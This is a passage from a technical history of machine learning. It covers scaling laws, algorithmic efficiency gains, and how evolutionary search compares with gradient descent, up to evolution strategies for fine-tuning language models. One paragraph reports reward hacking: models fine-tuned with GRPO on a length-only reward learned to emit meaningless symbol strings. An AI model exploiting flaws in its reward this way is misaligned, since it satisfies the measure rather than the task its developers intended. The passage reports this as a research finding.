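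Most earlier theory predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, but Hestness and colleagues mostly found values between −0.07 and −0.35. A million times more data would cut the error by a factor of 1,000 with an exponent of −0.5, but by a factor of only 2.6 with −0.07. Better network designs usually lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) called the pattern strikingly consistent, but noted that it did not yet let anyone predict a particular model's error.

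Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, provided such predictions for transformers. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. With compute divided well between model size and data, they found

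L(C) = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050

where C is the training compute in FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by about 11%.

The formula can predict the loss of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI trained later in 2020 with about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP:

1. Divide 2.7 × 10²⁸ by 3.1 × 10²³, which gives about 87,000.
2. Raise this to the power 0.050, which gives a loss of about 1.77.
3. Convert it to perplexity: e^1.77 ≈ 5.9.

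For a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, the same steps give a loss of 2.64 and a perplexity of 14. OpenAI found that GPT-3's loss stayed close to the trend from smaller models, although GPT-3 used about 100 times more compute than those models. The exact numbers depend on the text and how it is divided into tokens, so this comparison tests the trend rather than the exact values.

Kaplan and colleagues also compared transformers with LSTMs of the same size. The two did equally well on tokens near the beginning of a passage, but the transformers did better on later ones. An LSTM has to compress all the earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can access each one directly. The shape of a transformer mattered much less. A model with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrow layers.

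### Hoffmann's correction

Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most new compute on larger models. By their estimate, a tenfold increase in compute called for 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. Their formula is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

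where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The last two terms are the penalties for having too small a model and too little data.

DeepMind tested the new advice by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model, Gopher. The formula predicts that Chinchilla should do better:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Model-size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
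|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every test, despite being a quarter of the size. Gundlach and colleagues explain that later studies traced Kaplan's error to the small size of the models, the uncounted vocabulary parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. They calculate that following Kaplan's advice would have taken less than ten times the necessary compute over much of the range that developers used. That is a lot of waste, but the models would still have kept improving.

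The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan's simpler formula has no such floor, so at a large enough scale it predicts a loss of almost zero, which Kaplan and colleagues knew was impossible. Gundlach and colleagues list other estimates of the floor between about 1.7 and 2.0, depending on the text and the fit. The floor's exact value matters more as models approach it, and Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.25 above Hoffmann's estimate.

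### Separating the method from the machine

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader, which he describes in *Deep Neural Nets* as having about 1,000 neurons and 7,291 training images of 16 × 16 pixels. Training took three days in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. The faster computer did not by itself make the network more accurate. Karpathy's copy misread 4.1% of the test digits, compared with 5.0% in the original paper, but he could not match every detail of the original.

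Karpathy then added newer techniques, such as a better way of choosing step sizes and small random shifts of the training images. These cut the error by about 60%, to 1.6%, with the same images and almost the same network. Some needed longer training, so they also depended on the faster computer. Further improvement was harder without more data or a larger network. The experiment is small, but it suggests that 33 years of better methods would have helped the 1989 network a lot, and that much of the benefit of faster computers came from training larger networks on more data.

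Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute language models needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues later removed the improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most had reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and all the changes they tested, including the switch from an LSTM, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

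Most of the missing progress may come from changes whose benefit grows with compute. After subtracting an estimated floor of 1.9, Gundlach and colleagues found that loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer. These exponents imply that the LSTM's compute disadvantage grows as C^0.28, or about 48-fold for each million-fold increase in compute. A transformer without the improvements made after 2017 had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so those improvements mostly shifted the loss curve down without making it much steeper.

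At 2023 compute levels, these trends imply a total saving of about 3,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers and from Hoffmann's correction. The direction of the result is much more certain than its size, because the models in the experiments were small and the extrapolation covers a factor of tens of thousands in compute. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% either way gives totals from about 500-fold to 36,000-fold.

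These experiments kept the training text the same. Patel and his co-author varied it, combining model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that much of what researchers had called algorithmic progress may have come from better data and a few changes that matter more at large scale.

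### Why neural networks won

The best explanation for why neural networks overtook n-gram models and kernel machines is that they learn their own features. A network that represents "cat" and "ocelot" by similar numbers can apply what it learns about one to the other. An n-gram model needs examples of each phrase separately, and a kernel machine has to use the similarity measure it was given. Learned features don't explain why transformers beat LSTMs, since both have them. The important difference there seems to be that transformers have direct access to earlier text.

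Large networks were trainable partly because their loss is smooth and has many dimensions. Small changes in the weights usually cause small changes in the error, which was not true of changes to the instructions in Friedberg's programs. But smoothness can't explain why networks beat kernel machines, whose loss has only global minima and is even easier to minimize.

Graphics processors clearly helped neural networks, because training one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which these chips do very quickly. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, writes that the available hardware and software have greatly influenced neural network research. Transformers suit the chips especially well because they can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, while an LSTM must process them in order. But the transformer still did better than the LSTM in the comparison by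 Gundlach and colleagues, which leaves out this advantage because it counts operations rather than hours. It is harder to know whether different chips would have favored a different kind of method, an idea called the hardware lottery.

Plentiful data was necessary but not enough. Google's 2007 n-gram model was trained on two trillion words, several times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on in 2020, but the n-gram model could do much less.

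None of this explains why the curves are power laws. A common suggestion is that they come from power laws already in the data, such as the way a few words are very common and most are rare. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) tested this by training transformers to predict random walks on networks of points. The loss still followed scaling laws when the data had no power-law structure. The paper also trained transformers on increasingly simplified versions of natural language, down to text in which each word depends only on the one before. The exponents changed steadily as the language became simpler, so the data do affect how steep a scaling curve is.

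## How much slower mutation and selection are than gradient descent

Given enough compute, mutation and selection could have trained the same large neural networks as gradient descent, because they can follow the same smooth loss downhill. Theoretical work from 2026 suggests that they can need far fewer extra trials than was usually thought, but only on smooth landscapes. The usual view was that the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which would rule out evolution for a network with a billion parameters.

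### What a gradient costs

Backpropagation breaks a calculation into simple operations and works back through them. For example, a network might have one weight, w = 3, one input, x = 2, and the loss (wx − y)², where the correct answer is y = 5.

1. Run the calculation forward and store each result: wx is 6, the difference from y is 1, and the loss is 1.
2. Go back from the end. The loss is the square of the difference, so its slope with respect to the difference is 2 × 1 = 2. The difference rises one for one with wx, so the slope with respect to wx is also 2. Raising w by 1 raises wx by 2, so the slope with respect to w is 2 × 2 = 4.

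The backward pass processes each stored operation once. Kakade writes in *Auto-Differentiation, Computation Graphs, and Evaluation Traces* that computing all the slopes together takes at most five times as much computation as the original calculation, and he credits this result to papers from 1983 and 1989. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*, by Bolte, Boustany and colleagues, extends the principle to many functions with kinks. This matters because modern networks often use units whose response has a kink.

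Without backpropagation, the gradient can be estimated by nudging one parameter at a time and rerunning the network each time. For a billion parameters, that takes a billion and one runs, while backpropagation takes the equivalent of five or fewer.

### Estimating the gradient from random trials

Each trial of an evolution strategy (ES) returns only one number, but many trials together give an estimate of the gradient. Suppose the fitness F is close to a straight slope near the current parameters θ, with gradient g. A trial in a random direction ε then gives

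F(θ + σε) ≈ F(θ) + σ (g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + g_dε_d)

where d is the number of parameters, σ is the size of the perturbation, and each εᵢ is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The strategy multiplies each trial's fitness by its direction ε, divides by σ, and averages over the trials:

- The F(θ) term averages to zero, since each entry of ε is negative as often as positive.
- The first entry of the remaining term is (g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + …) ε₁. The average of ε₁² is 1 and the average of ε₂ε₁ is 0, so only g₁ remains. The same holds for every other entry.

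The average is therefore g, the gradient itself. The difficulty is how many trials it takes to get close to that average. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the error for N random directions, each tried both forwards and backwards:

average squared error = (d + 1) / N × |g|²

Only the gradient's direction is useful, and each trial adds random movement in all the others. With a billion parameters and 1,000 sampled directions, the typical error in an evolution strategy's gradient estimate is about 1,000 times as long as the gradient. To make the error no longer than the gradient, the strategy needs about a billion directions, or two billion runs at two per direction.

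This fits an older theoretical result, cited in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), that the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters for general non-smooth problems.

### Early tests on small networks

Some early experiments nevertheless favored evolution. *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms* (Montana and Davis, 1989) reported that a genetic algorithm (GA) improved on backpropagation in training the weights of a network that classified sonar images. Montana and Davis had gradually built knowledge of the task into the GA.

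Hiroaki Kitano of Carnegie Mellon University objected that nobody could repeat the test, because the paper did not specify its version of backpropagation and outsiders could not get the data. His *Empirical Studies on the Speed of Convergence of Neural Network Training* (1990) compared the methods on public problems and included quickprop, the fastest variant of backpropagation known at the time. Kitano counted one genetic algorithm evaluation as half a training cycle, because it runs the network forward but not backward.

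The first problem was to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on, using a network with two hidden units. Ordinary backpropagation took an average of 286 cycles, and the better version of quickprop took 92. A hybrid method, which evolved rough weights and then refined them by backpropagation, took 131 cycles with a population of 50 and 101 with a population of 20. A parallel version of the hybrid took 33 cycles, but it did worse than quickprop on larger problems.

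Those larger problems were encoders, in which a network has to copy a pattern with a single 1 from its inputs to its outputs through a narrow middle layer. This table shows the cost of reducing the error to 10% of the maximum possible:

| Units (input-middle-output) | Numbers evolved | GA evaluations | GA cost in cycles | Quickprop cycles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2 | 14 | 133 | 67 | 8.8 | 8 |
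| 3-2-3 | 20 | 2,950 | 1,475 | 9.2 | 160 |
| 4-2-4 | 26 | 3,800 | 1,900 | 9.6 | 198 |
| 8-3-8 | 67 | 2,800 | 1,400 | 9.7 | 144 |
| 10-5-10 | 125 | 1,150 | 575 | 2.4 | 240 |
| 16-4-16 | 164 | 1,950 | 975 | 7.2 | 135 |

The genetic algorithm also did worse than backpropagation on a problem chosen to be hard for backpropagation. The task was to classify 194 points by which of two intertwined spirals they lay on, using a network with 138 weights. Kitano concluded that genetic search was at best as efficient as the faster kinds of backpropagation on very small networks, and far less efficient on larger ones.

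The table supports a large gap, but it can't show how the gap grows with network size. The ratio has no clear trend after the smallest network, and the target became easier as the networks grew. A network that outputs only zeros has 25% of the maximum error on the 4-2-4 problem but 6% on the 16-4-16 problem, so it meets the target on the larger problem without learning anything.

Other researchers found evolution faster. Yao's *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks* (1999) cites three tests in which a genetic algorithm took 3 hours and 20 minutes in total, while a standard form of backpropagation took 23 hours and 40 minutes. In another comparison, evolution was half as fast as backpropagation on Kitano's first problem but ten times faster at detecting whether seven bits contain an odd number of 1s, a task where gradients are a poor guide. Yao attributes much of the disagreement to researchers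 comparing an improved genetic algorithm with plain backpropagation, or the reverse.

### Why recombining two networks rarely helps

Kitano also examined recombination. In a problem where fitness is the number of 1s in a string, 0.47% of reproductions by parents in the top quarter produced a new best string, compared with about 0.1% for the other quarters. For neural networks, the top quarter's rate was only 0.15%, not much higher than the 0.05% to 0.11% for the rest. A weight that works well in one network may be useless in another, because its effect depends on the other weights.

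Two equally good networks can produce bad offspring. Suppose one parent has a unit that detects vertical lines followed by a unit that detects horizontal lines, and the other parent has the same units in reverse order. Both parents produce the same outputs, but a child that takes its first unit from one parent and its second from the other has two copies of one detector and lacks the other. Ten hidden units can be arranged in 3.6 million equivalent orders. Yao calls this the permutation problem and notes that it is less of a problem for methods that rely on mutation.

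### Selection follows the gradient on average

The simplest such method keeps one parent, makes one or more mutated copies, and replaces the parent with the best copy if that copy is at least as good. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, proves that when mutations are small, this procedure follows the gradient on average, with added noise.

Each mutation has a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. On a smooth landscape, a very small sideways movement leaves the loss almost unchanged, so whether a copy has a lower loss than its parent depends almost entirely on the part along the gradient. Selection keeps the mutations that lower the loss, while their sideways parts point in random directions and cancel out over many steps.

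Half of all very small mutations reduce the loss slightly, even though few of them point near the gradient when there are many parameters. By a formula in Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic's *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, a random direction lies within 80 degrees of the gradient about 4% of the time with 100 parameters, but only once in about 60 million tries with 1,000.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) had already shown that evolving a network's weights by very small mutations is equivalent to noisy gradient descent. Whitelam's main addition is an estimate of how much the noise slows learning.

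### The slowdown and the effective rank

Sideways movement is harmless where the landscape is flat, but it raises the loss where the landscape curves upward. Let S be the sum of the curvatures in all directions. With one mutated copy per generation, the average change in the loss is

−σ |g| / √(2π) + σ² S / 4

The first term is the progress along the gradient, and the second is the increase in loss from the noise. Very small mutations make little progress, and with large ones, curvature raises the loss more than the progress lowers it. At the best mutation size, the loss falls by |g|² / (2πS) per trial.

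Gradient descent moves in only one direction, so what limits its step is the largest single curvature, λ. It lowers the loss by roughly |g|² / λ per step. Dividing one rate by the other gives

slowdown ≈ 2π × S / λ

The ratio S / λ is the effective rank. If a landscape has three directions with curvatures of 10, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 12 / 10 = 1.2. It would be 3 if all three curvatures were equal.

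The effective rank explains how a model can gain parameters without becoming harder to evolve. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a linear model in which every input appears twice, so it has twice as many weights. Only the sum of each pair of weights affects the output. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so random movement in these extra directions does not make the model worse.

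Large networks also have many nearly flat directions and a few strongly curved ones. If the curvatures are ranked from largest to smallest, the k-th is often roughly proportional to k^(−a), and Whitelam cites measurements of a between about 0.8 and 1.3. His formula then gives these slowdowns:

| a | Effective rank, billion parameters | Slowdown, million parameters | Slowdown, billion parameters |
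|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all curvatures equal) | 1 billion | 6 million | 6 billion |
| 0.8 | 311 | 470 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 21 | 90 | 130 |
| 1.3 | 3.9 | 24 | 25 |

The slowdown counts trials per step of gradient descent. A gradient step takes about three times as much compute as a trial, which only runs the network forward, so the difference in compute is about a third of the slowdown. For a = 0.8 and a billion parameters, evolution would need around 650 times as much compute as gradient descent. If AI chips' performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, making up that difference would take about 16 years, or about 54 years with equal curvatures.

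These estimates are much less certain than the proof that selection follows the gradient. They assume that the loss is smooth and locally quadratic, and that its curvatures are all positive and stay the same near the path of the search. Real networks can violate all of these assumptions, and Whitelam calls the estimate a plausible scaling argument. His simulations matched the formula over a 100,000-fold range of sizes, but they used artificial quadratic losses. The neural network he used to check the link with gradient descent had only 241 parameters, and the two methods stopped matching once the gradient became small compared with the mutation size times the largest curvature.

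The estimated slowdown also depends heavily on the exponent. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a value of about 2 for pretrained language models, which would reduce the slowdown to a factor of about 10. At 0.8, about three-quarters of the total curvature lies beyond the million most curved directions, so a small error in estimating the tiny curvatures of the remaining directions changes the answer considerably. As in Kitano's day, the result also depends on which version of gradient descent is used for comparison. Whitelam's formula uses plain gradient descent, but engineers normally use faster variants.

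### Larger populations help only a little

Making more copies per generation lets selection pick a better one, but the benefit grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of copies. At the same mutation size, a generation with 1,000 copies makes about eight times as much progress as one with a single copy, and a generation with a million copies makes about 12 times as much. Testing one copy at a time is therefore most efficient on a single processor. A parallel computer can save time by testing the copies simultaneously, but it uses the same total compute.

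Evolution strategies (ES) benefit more from large populations than methods that keep only the best copy, because they average all the trials. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits each ES update into a useful part of length α and a sideways part of length α√((d − 1) / N), where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of trials. For seven billion parameters and 30 trials, the sideways part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. But it worsens the objective by α²S / (2N) on average, which depends on the total curvature S rather than directly on the number of parameters. Doubling the number of trials halves this harm, so the strategy can take a longer step. The gain levels off once the sideways part does little harm.

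Dailey and colleagues also show that perturbations can be too small. If the measured score fluctuates for other reasons, a tiny perturbation changes it by less than the fluctuations do. Whitelam's theory has no such fluctuations, so the mutation size that is best in the theory may be too small in practice.

### Modules that have to change together

Following the gradient on average does not make evolution behave like gradient descent in every case. Suppose a network contains two identical modules and a check that severely reduces its performance if they differ. A simple version has one number in each module, a and b, both starting at 0, and a fitness of

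(a + b) / 2 − 1,000 (a − b)²

The penalty has no slope when a and b are equal, so the gradient is ½ for both. Gradient descent raises them by the same amount and never incurs the penalty. Independent mutations of typical size 0.1 change the first term by about 0.07 but incur an average penalty of 20. Mutations have to be about 300 times smaller before the gains are comparable to the losses. Selection therefore tends to preserve the two modules, while gradient descent changes them easily.

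### What evolution can learn in principle

Learning theory sets a limit that applies even when there is no gradient. In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published a model of which abilities can evolve with realistic resources. *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) describes each step of the model as choosing the fittest candidate from a small pool of mutations of the current candidate. Fitness is how often a candidate's yes-or-no answers agree with an ideal function. A class of functions is evolvable if the number of steps, the size of the pool and the calculation per step all grow at most moderately with the size of the problem.

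Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable classes of functions are exactly those that can be learned through "correlational statistical queries". A learner restricted to these queries can only propose a function and receive an estimate of how well it performs, without seeing individual examples. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* (2013) notes that Feldman's general method of turning such a learner into an evolutionary process may need arbitrarily complex representations. The theorem therefore guarantees that some evolutionary process exists, but that process may not resemble any that an engineer would use or that occurs in nature.

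Two kinds of functions show the difference. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) reports Valiant's results that evolution can learn "and" rules when all inputs are equally likely, but not parity functions, which say whether a certain group of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Suppose the ideal function depends on the first two bits:

| Candidate uses | Agreement with the "and" rule | Agreement with the parity function |
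|---|---|---|
| First bit | 75% | 50% |
| An irrelevant bit | 50% | 50% |
| First two bits and an irrelevant one | 87.5% | 50% |
| First two bits | 100% | 100% |

Selection can improve candidates for the "and" rule because better ones score higher, but for parity every wrong group of bits scores exactly 50%. With 50 input bits there are about 10¹⁵ groups, and selection can't favor the wrong ones that are close to the right one. A learner that can examine individual examples can find the right group by solving a modest number of linear equations.

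A more informative fitness measure can make more classes of functions evolvable. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) explains that this happens when candidates give graded answers instead of yes or no, and fitness is based on squared error. Even then, parity functions are not evolvable.

Valiant's model distinguishes only moderate from explosive growth in the computation needed to learn, so it can't be used to determine whether evolution is 25 or 2,000 times slower than gradient descent. It does show that ordinary learning methods can learn anything that mutation and selection can, because an ordinary learner can imitate any evolutionary process in the model.

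### Why this does not rescue the evolution of programs

Whitelam's result depends on mutations that can be made as small as necessary. In a program, the smallest possible change replaces one symbol, and that can alter the answer completely, as Minsky saw in Friedberg's machine. Selection therefore has no slope to follow, and the effective rank is undefined because there is no curvature to add up. Whitelam contrasts his smooth landscapes with the discrete, rugged ones on which Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compared genetic algorithms with hill climbing.

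Averaging fitness over random perturbations can smooth out some of its jumps. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) points out that the average fitness has a gradient even where the fitness is discontinuous. But this requires candidates made of real numbers, and enough of the perturbed copies must score differently. If only one copy in 10¹⁵ passes a pass-or-fail test, every copy that an evolution strategy tries will normally fail.

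A network's design can have the same problem as a program, even though its weights do not. Yao notes that adding or removing a unit or connection is a discrete change, and that similar designs may perform very differently.

Small mutations therefore work best on smooth problems, where gradient descent is usually available and needs less compute. Whitelam sees no need for genetic algorithms on such problems. He recommends them where gradients are unreliable or impossible to calculate, as in laboratory experiments.

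## 2017–2026: evolution strategies return

Gradients are also hard to obtain when a network learns to play a video game or make a robot walk. Backpropagation can't work back through the game or the physics simulator, so it can't show how each weight affected the final score. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from such scores, called rewards, instead of from correct answers. Policy gradient methods, one common approach, let the network choose its actions partly at random and then use backpropagation to make the actions that came before high rewards more likely. This gives only a noisy estimate of the true gradient, so evolution strategies (ES) are at less of a disadvantage here than in ordinary training.

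### Sharing scores instead of gradients

In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used an evolution strategy to train networks for both kinds of task. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* describes how they split the work among more than a thousand processors:

1. Give every processor the same network and the same list of random seeds. A seed is a number from which a computer can generate a long, repeatable sequence of random noise.
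2. Each processor generates noise from its own seed, adds it to the weights, plays a whole game with the altered network and sends the score to all the others.
3. Each processor regenerates the noise that the others used, weights it by their scores and updates its copy of the network. All the copies remain identical, so go back to step 2.

For a network with a million weights, a processor that uses policy gradients has to send a million numbers per update, while one that uses evolution strategies with shared seeds sends one number per trial.

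The hardest test was to make a simulated humanoid walk. This took about 11 hours on 18 processor cores (198 core-hours) and 10 minutes on 1,440 (240 core-hours), so the extra cores saved time but not compute.

On Atari video games, training with ES took about an hour per game on 720 processors. With roughly the same amount of network computation, ES did about as well as a policy gradient method called A3C, scoring higher in 23 games and lower in 28. ES needed about three times as many frames of play, but used less computation per frame because it ran no backward passes. On simpler robot tasks, it needed between 0.3 and 7.9 times as much simulated experience as TRPO, another policy gradient method.

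ES has an advantage in long games because it draws its noise once per game, while a policy gradient method adds randomness to every action, so the noise in its estimate grows with the number of actions. But ES depended heavily on the design of the network. In some Atari games, the altered networks always took the same action whatever was on the screen, so their scores didn't show which alterations were better. Salimans and his colleagues had to add a normalization step that made the networks more sensitive to small differences between images.

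### Genetic algorithms and random search also compete

Later in 2017, Uber released five papers on evolving large networks. One of them, *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017), tried a very simple genetic algorithm (GA) on networks with more than four million weights. The GA tests 1,000 networks, picks parents at random from the best, and adds noise to their weights to make the next generation. It does not recombine networks, and it keeps the best one unchanged. The program stores each network as the list of random seeds for its mutations, which takes only a few thousand bytes.

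The team tested 13 Atari games. The table shows four of them, with DQN and A3C as the gradient-based methods:

| | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames of play | 200 million | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Network computation (GA = 1) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
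| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |

A3C had the best score in four games, and DQN, ES and the GA each had the best in three. The GA also scaled to some extent. Running it six times longer improved its score in every game, with a median gain of about 40% in the 12 games with positive scores.

Random search tests random networks and keeps the best one. It beat DQN in three games, ES in three and A3C in six, so some of these games were much easier than the leading methods' scores had suggested. The comparison also used the original version of DQN, which other researchers had already improved. On humanoid walking, the GA took about 15 times as long as ES and did slightly worse.

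The walking test did not require a neural network. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear controllers, in which each movement is a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings. Their method tests each random change to the weights in both directions, as ES often does, and discards the least useful changes. Half of 100 runs solved the humanoid task within 21 minutes on 48 processors, or about 17 processor-hours, compared with 240 for OpenAI's fastest run. The best controllers earned the highest reward anyone had reported on the task, though results varied widely between runs.

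Random search works well here because the controllers have few weights and the episodes are long. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) gives an example in which searching over actions involves 6,000 dimensions, while searching over weights involves only 17. These results are therefore weak evidence on whether ES can train networks that need millions of weights.

Evolution had a clearer advantage in a maze that Such and his colleagues designed to mislead. A robot earned more reward for a shorter straight-line distance to the exit, which led it into dead ends. ES, DQN, the ordinary GA and a relative of A3C all failed. A GA that ignored the reward and favored networks that reached new places found the exit. The gradient-based methods might also have succeeded with a similar incentive to explore, but the team did not test this.

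### The cost when the gradient is available

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured how far ES falls short of backpropagation on a task where backpropagation works. They trained a network with 3.3 million weights to read handwritten digits, using 10,000 random trials for each update. The correlation between the ES estimate and the true gradient was 3.9%. The error formula in Kaya and Hashemi gives the same figure if the trials tested 5,000 directions, each forwards and backwards.

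Despite this weak correlation, ES classified 96.99% of the test digits correctly after 2,000 updates, compared with 98.69% for gradient descent. When Zhang and his colleagues added enough noise to the true gradient to match the 3.9% correlation, gradient descent produced almost the same learning curve as ES. Gradient descent is somewhat noisy even without added noise, since the true gradients of two random batches of 50 images had a correlation of only 39%.

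But each ES update ran the network forward 10,000 times on its batch, while gradient descent needed one forward and one backward pass. ES therefore used about 3,300 times as much compute and still made more than twice as many errors. A later version, which gave each trial its own random sample of images, reached 99% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not suggest using ES instead of gradient descent for such tasks.

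Researchers at Uber wondered whether evolved networks would revive as deep learning had. This did not happen in the next few years, and the digit experiment suggests why. Backpropagation works as well on a language model's prediction error as it does on digits, so ES would have been similarly wasteful there. In games, ES mainly saved time for laboratories with hundreds of spare processors. It was also poorly suited to graphics processors (GPUs), because every trial needed its own altered copy of the weights.

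### Fine-tuning with 30 copies

After training a language model to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it, often by reinforcement learning. For example, a program can check the final answer to a math problem, but it can't identify which of the model's hundreds of tokens made the answer right or wrong. GRPO, a widely used policy gradient method, samples several answers to each question and makes the tokens in the better-than-average answers more likely.

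ES seemed hopeless for models with billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, cite a 2019 analysis in which the difficulty of searching over weights grows with the square of their number. They tried it anyway, on all the weights of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to every weight of each copy.
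2. Have each copy answer the training questions, always choosing its most likely next token, and calculate its reward.
3. Subtract the average reward of the 30 copies from each copy's reward, and divide by the standard deviation. Call the result Zₙ.
4. Update the original weights by θ ← θ + (α / 30) · Σ Zₙεₙ, where εₙ is the noise for copy n and α sets the step length. Go back to step 1.

The program needs little memory beyond the model because it adds the noise to one layer at a time and later subtracts the same noise.

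The main test was Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number made from given numbers. With 100, 50, 6 and 3, for instance, 950 is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. All the methods tested the same number of training samples. PPO is an older policy gradient method, and the GRPO column shows the better of two versions:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
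| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 35.3% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES won with every model, using the same settings throughout, although the team had tuned the other methods separately for each model.

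ES also seemed less likely than GRPO to exploit flaws in the reward. When the team rewarded a model only for giving answers of the right length, models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols. A small penalty for departing from the original model did not prevent this, but a larger one did. Models trained with ES never produced such strings in these tests, even without a penalty. The team suggests that ES favors solutions that still work after random changes to the weights, and a narrow trick might not survive such changes.

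### Stronger baselines shrink the lead

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the Countdown test on two of these models with the same ES code but a different implementation of GRPO:

| Model | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | ES, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues | ES, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 14.8% | 37.3% | 56.4% | 53.0% |
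| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 14.5% | 16.8% | 37.6% | 15.2% |

For the Llama model, the ES result is close to the original, but the GRPO result is more than twice the original one. Qiu and colleagues had probably compared ES with a weak version of GRPO, at least for this model. Similar mismatches had confused comparisons between genetic algorithms and backpropagation in the 1990s. With three more sets of math problems included, GRPO was ahead in seven of eight cases across both models, usually by three or four percentage points.

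Other tests favor ES. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) fine-tuned a newer four-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks. With 300 updates, ES beat GRPO on all four by 1.5 to 5.2 points. With 100 updates, it was slightly ahead on three and well behind on the fourth, chemistry questions. The evidence suggests that the methods are roughly equal, and that which one performs better depends on the model, the task and the tuning.

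### Random drift and forgetting

Models with similar scores on one task can still differ greatly. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown with ES and, separately, with GRPO. With ES, the model nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 updates. Further training hardly improved that score, but accuracy on HellaSwag, an older test of common sense, kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. ES changed the weights about 1,000 times as much as GRPO did, measured by the length of the total change.

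Hoy and colleagues explain most of this movement as a random walk. Each update contains a small useful part and a lot of leftover noise in directions that hardly affect the reward. Nothing pulls the weights back in those directions, so the noise accumulates:

length of the change ≈ α · √(dT / N)

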